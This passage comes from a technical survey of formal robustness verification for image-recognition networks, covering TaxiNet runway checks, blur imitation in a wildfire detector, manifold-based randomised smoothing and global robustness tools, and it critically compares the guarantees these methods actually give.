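It could not prove any case for the networks that recognise traffic signs, although 178 checks ran out of time. Durand and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible, a feature close to TaxiNet's centre line. They could prove its answer robust for only 16% of test pictures when the camera shifted by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when the camera rotated by up to one degree.

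They interpret this as a practical vulnerability, which may well be right, since nobody had trained the network to be robust. But an unproved case is not necessarily a failure, because the lines enclose some pictures that no camera movement produces, and a counterexample may be one of them. Running the network on a few hundred shifted versions of each picture would show how many of the unproved cases are real failures.

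When a change to the image has no convenient formula, one can train a network to imitate it. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, does this for blur. A small network calculates the blurred patch from four numbers: two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target. The verifier then treats this network and the detector as a single network. The proof covers only the imitated blur, but the study describes its difference from real blur as negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

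### Variation without a name

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee and, like the keypoint search, needs only the network's predictions. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common prediction. The larger the majority, the more the picture can be altered before that prediction could change.

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every pixel, which rarely resembles a natural change. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead shape the noise according to how the 500 most similar pictures in the dataset differ from one another, so nobody has to specify the change in advance. For a network that detects smiles, at a noise level of 0.5, this method gave correct and guaranteed answers for 92% of pictures, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

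However, the two methods define the noise level differently. At this level, ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every pixel, while the other method's noise has half the spread found among similar pictures. The guarantees therefore cover different regions, and comparing their percentages does not show which is stronger. Both guarantees apply to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the original network.

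### Comparison with rules over activations

Some methods that read features from the input image also need access to the network's internals. The keypoint search and the list of blurred pictures need only the network's outputs. DeepGame's guarantees also need a Lipschitz constant, and some tools that calculate one require the weights. VeeP's underlying verifier needs all the weights, whereas FGA needs only the activations at one layer and labelled images.

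A change in brightness has an exact definition, so there is no precision or recall to measure, and a proof about it can be read literally. But few features in safety requirements have such a definition. An engineer could imitate a shadow by darkening a chosen strip of the runway by up to 40%, but this would be only one artificial shadow in one image.

These methods also give better evidence of what affects the network's answer than a shadow rule, which can detect information that the later layers don't use. If changing one pixel turns "red" into "green", the answer depends on that pixel in that picture, but this doesn't show that the network represents the keypoint as a unit. High feature robustness is also ambiguous, since the grass may be hard to attack either because the network recognises it reliably or because it has little effect on the answer.

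Brightening a single runway picture does not change the aircraft's true position, so the correct output stays the same. A solver could therefore check the actual requirement for TaxiNet, an error of at most one metre, over a whole range of brightness. This avoids a problem with regions of activations, which have no single correct output.

But such a proof, like any proof of local robustness, would not cover other pictures with a centre line. Repeating it for more pictures gives only a statistical guarantee. If the proof succeeds for 50 randomly chosen pictures with a centre line, we can be 95% confident that it would fail for fewer than 6% of such pictures.

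*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) presents VHAGaR, a tool that covers every possible input. It supports six semantic changes. For each, it calculates an upper and a lower bound on the lowest confidence level above which the change can never alter the network's answer. This guarantee is much more general than one for a single picture, but "every possible input" includes noise that no camera would record, which may push the required confidence very high. The condition also concerns the network's confidence, and no confidence level separates pictures with a centre line from those without one.
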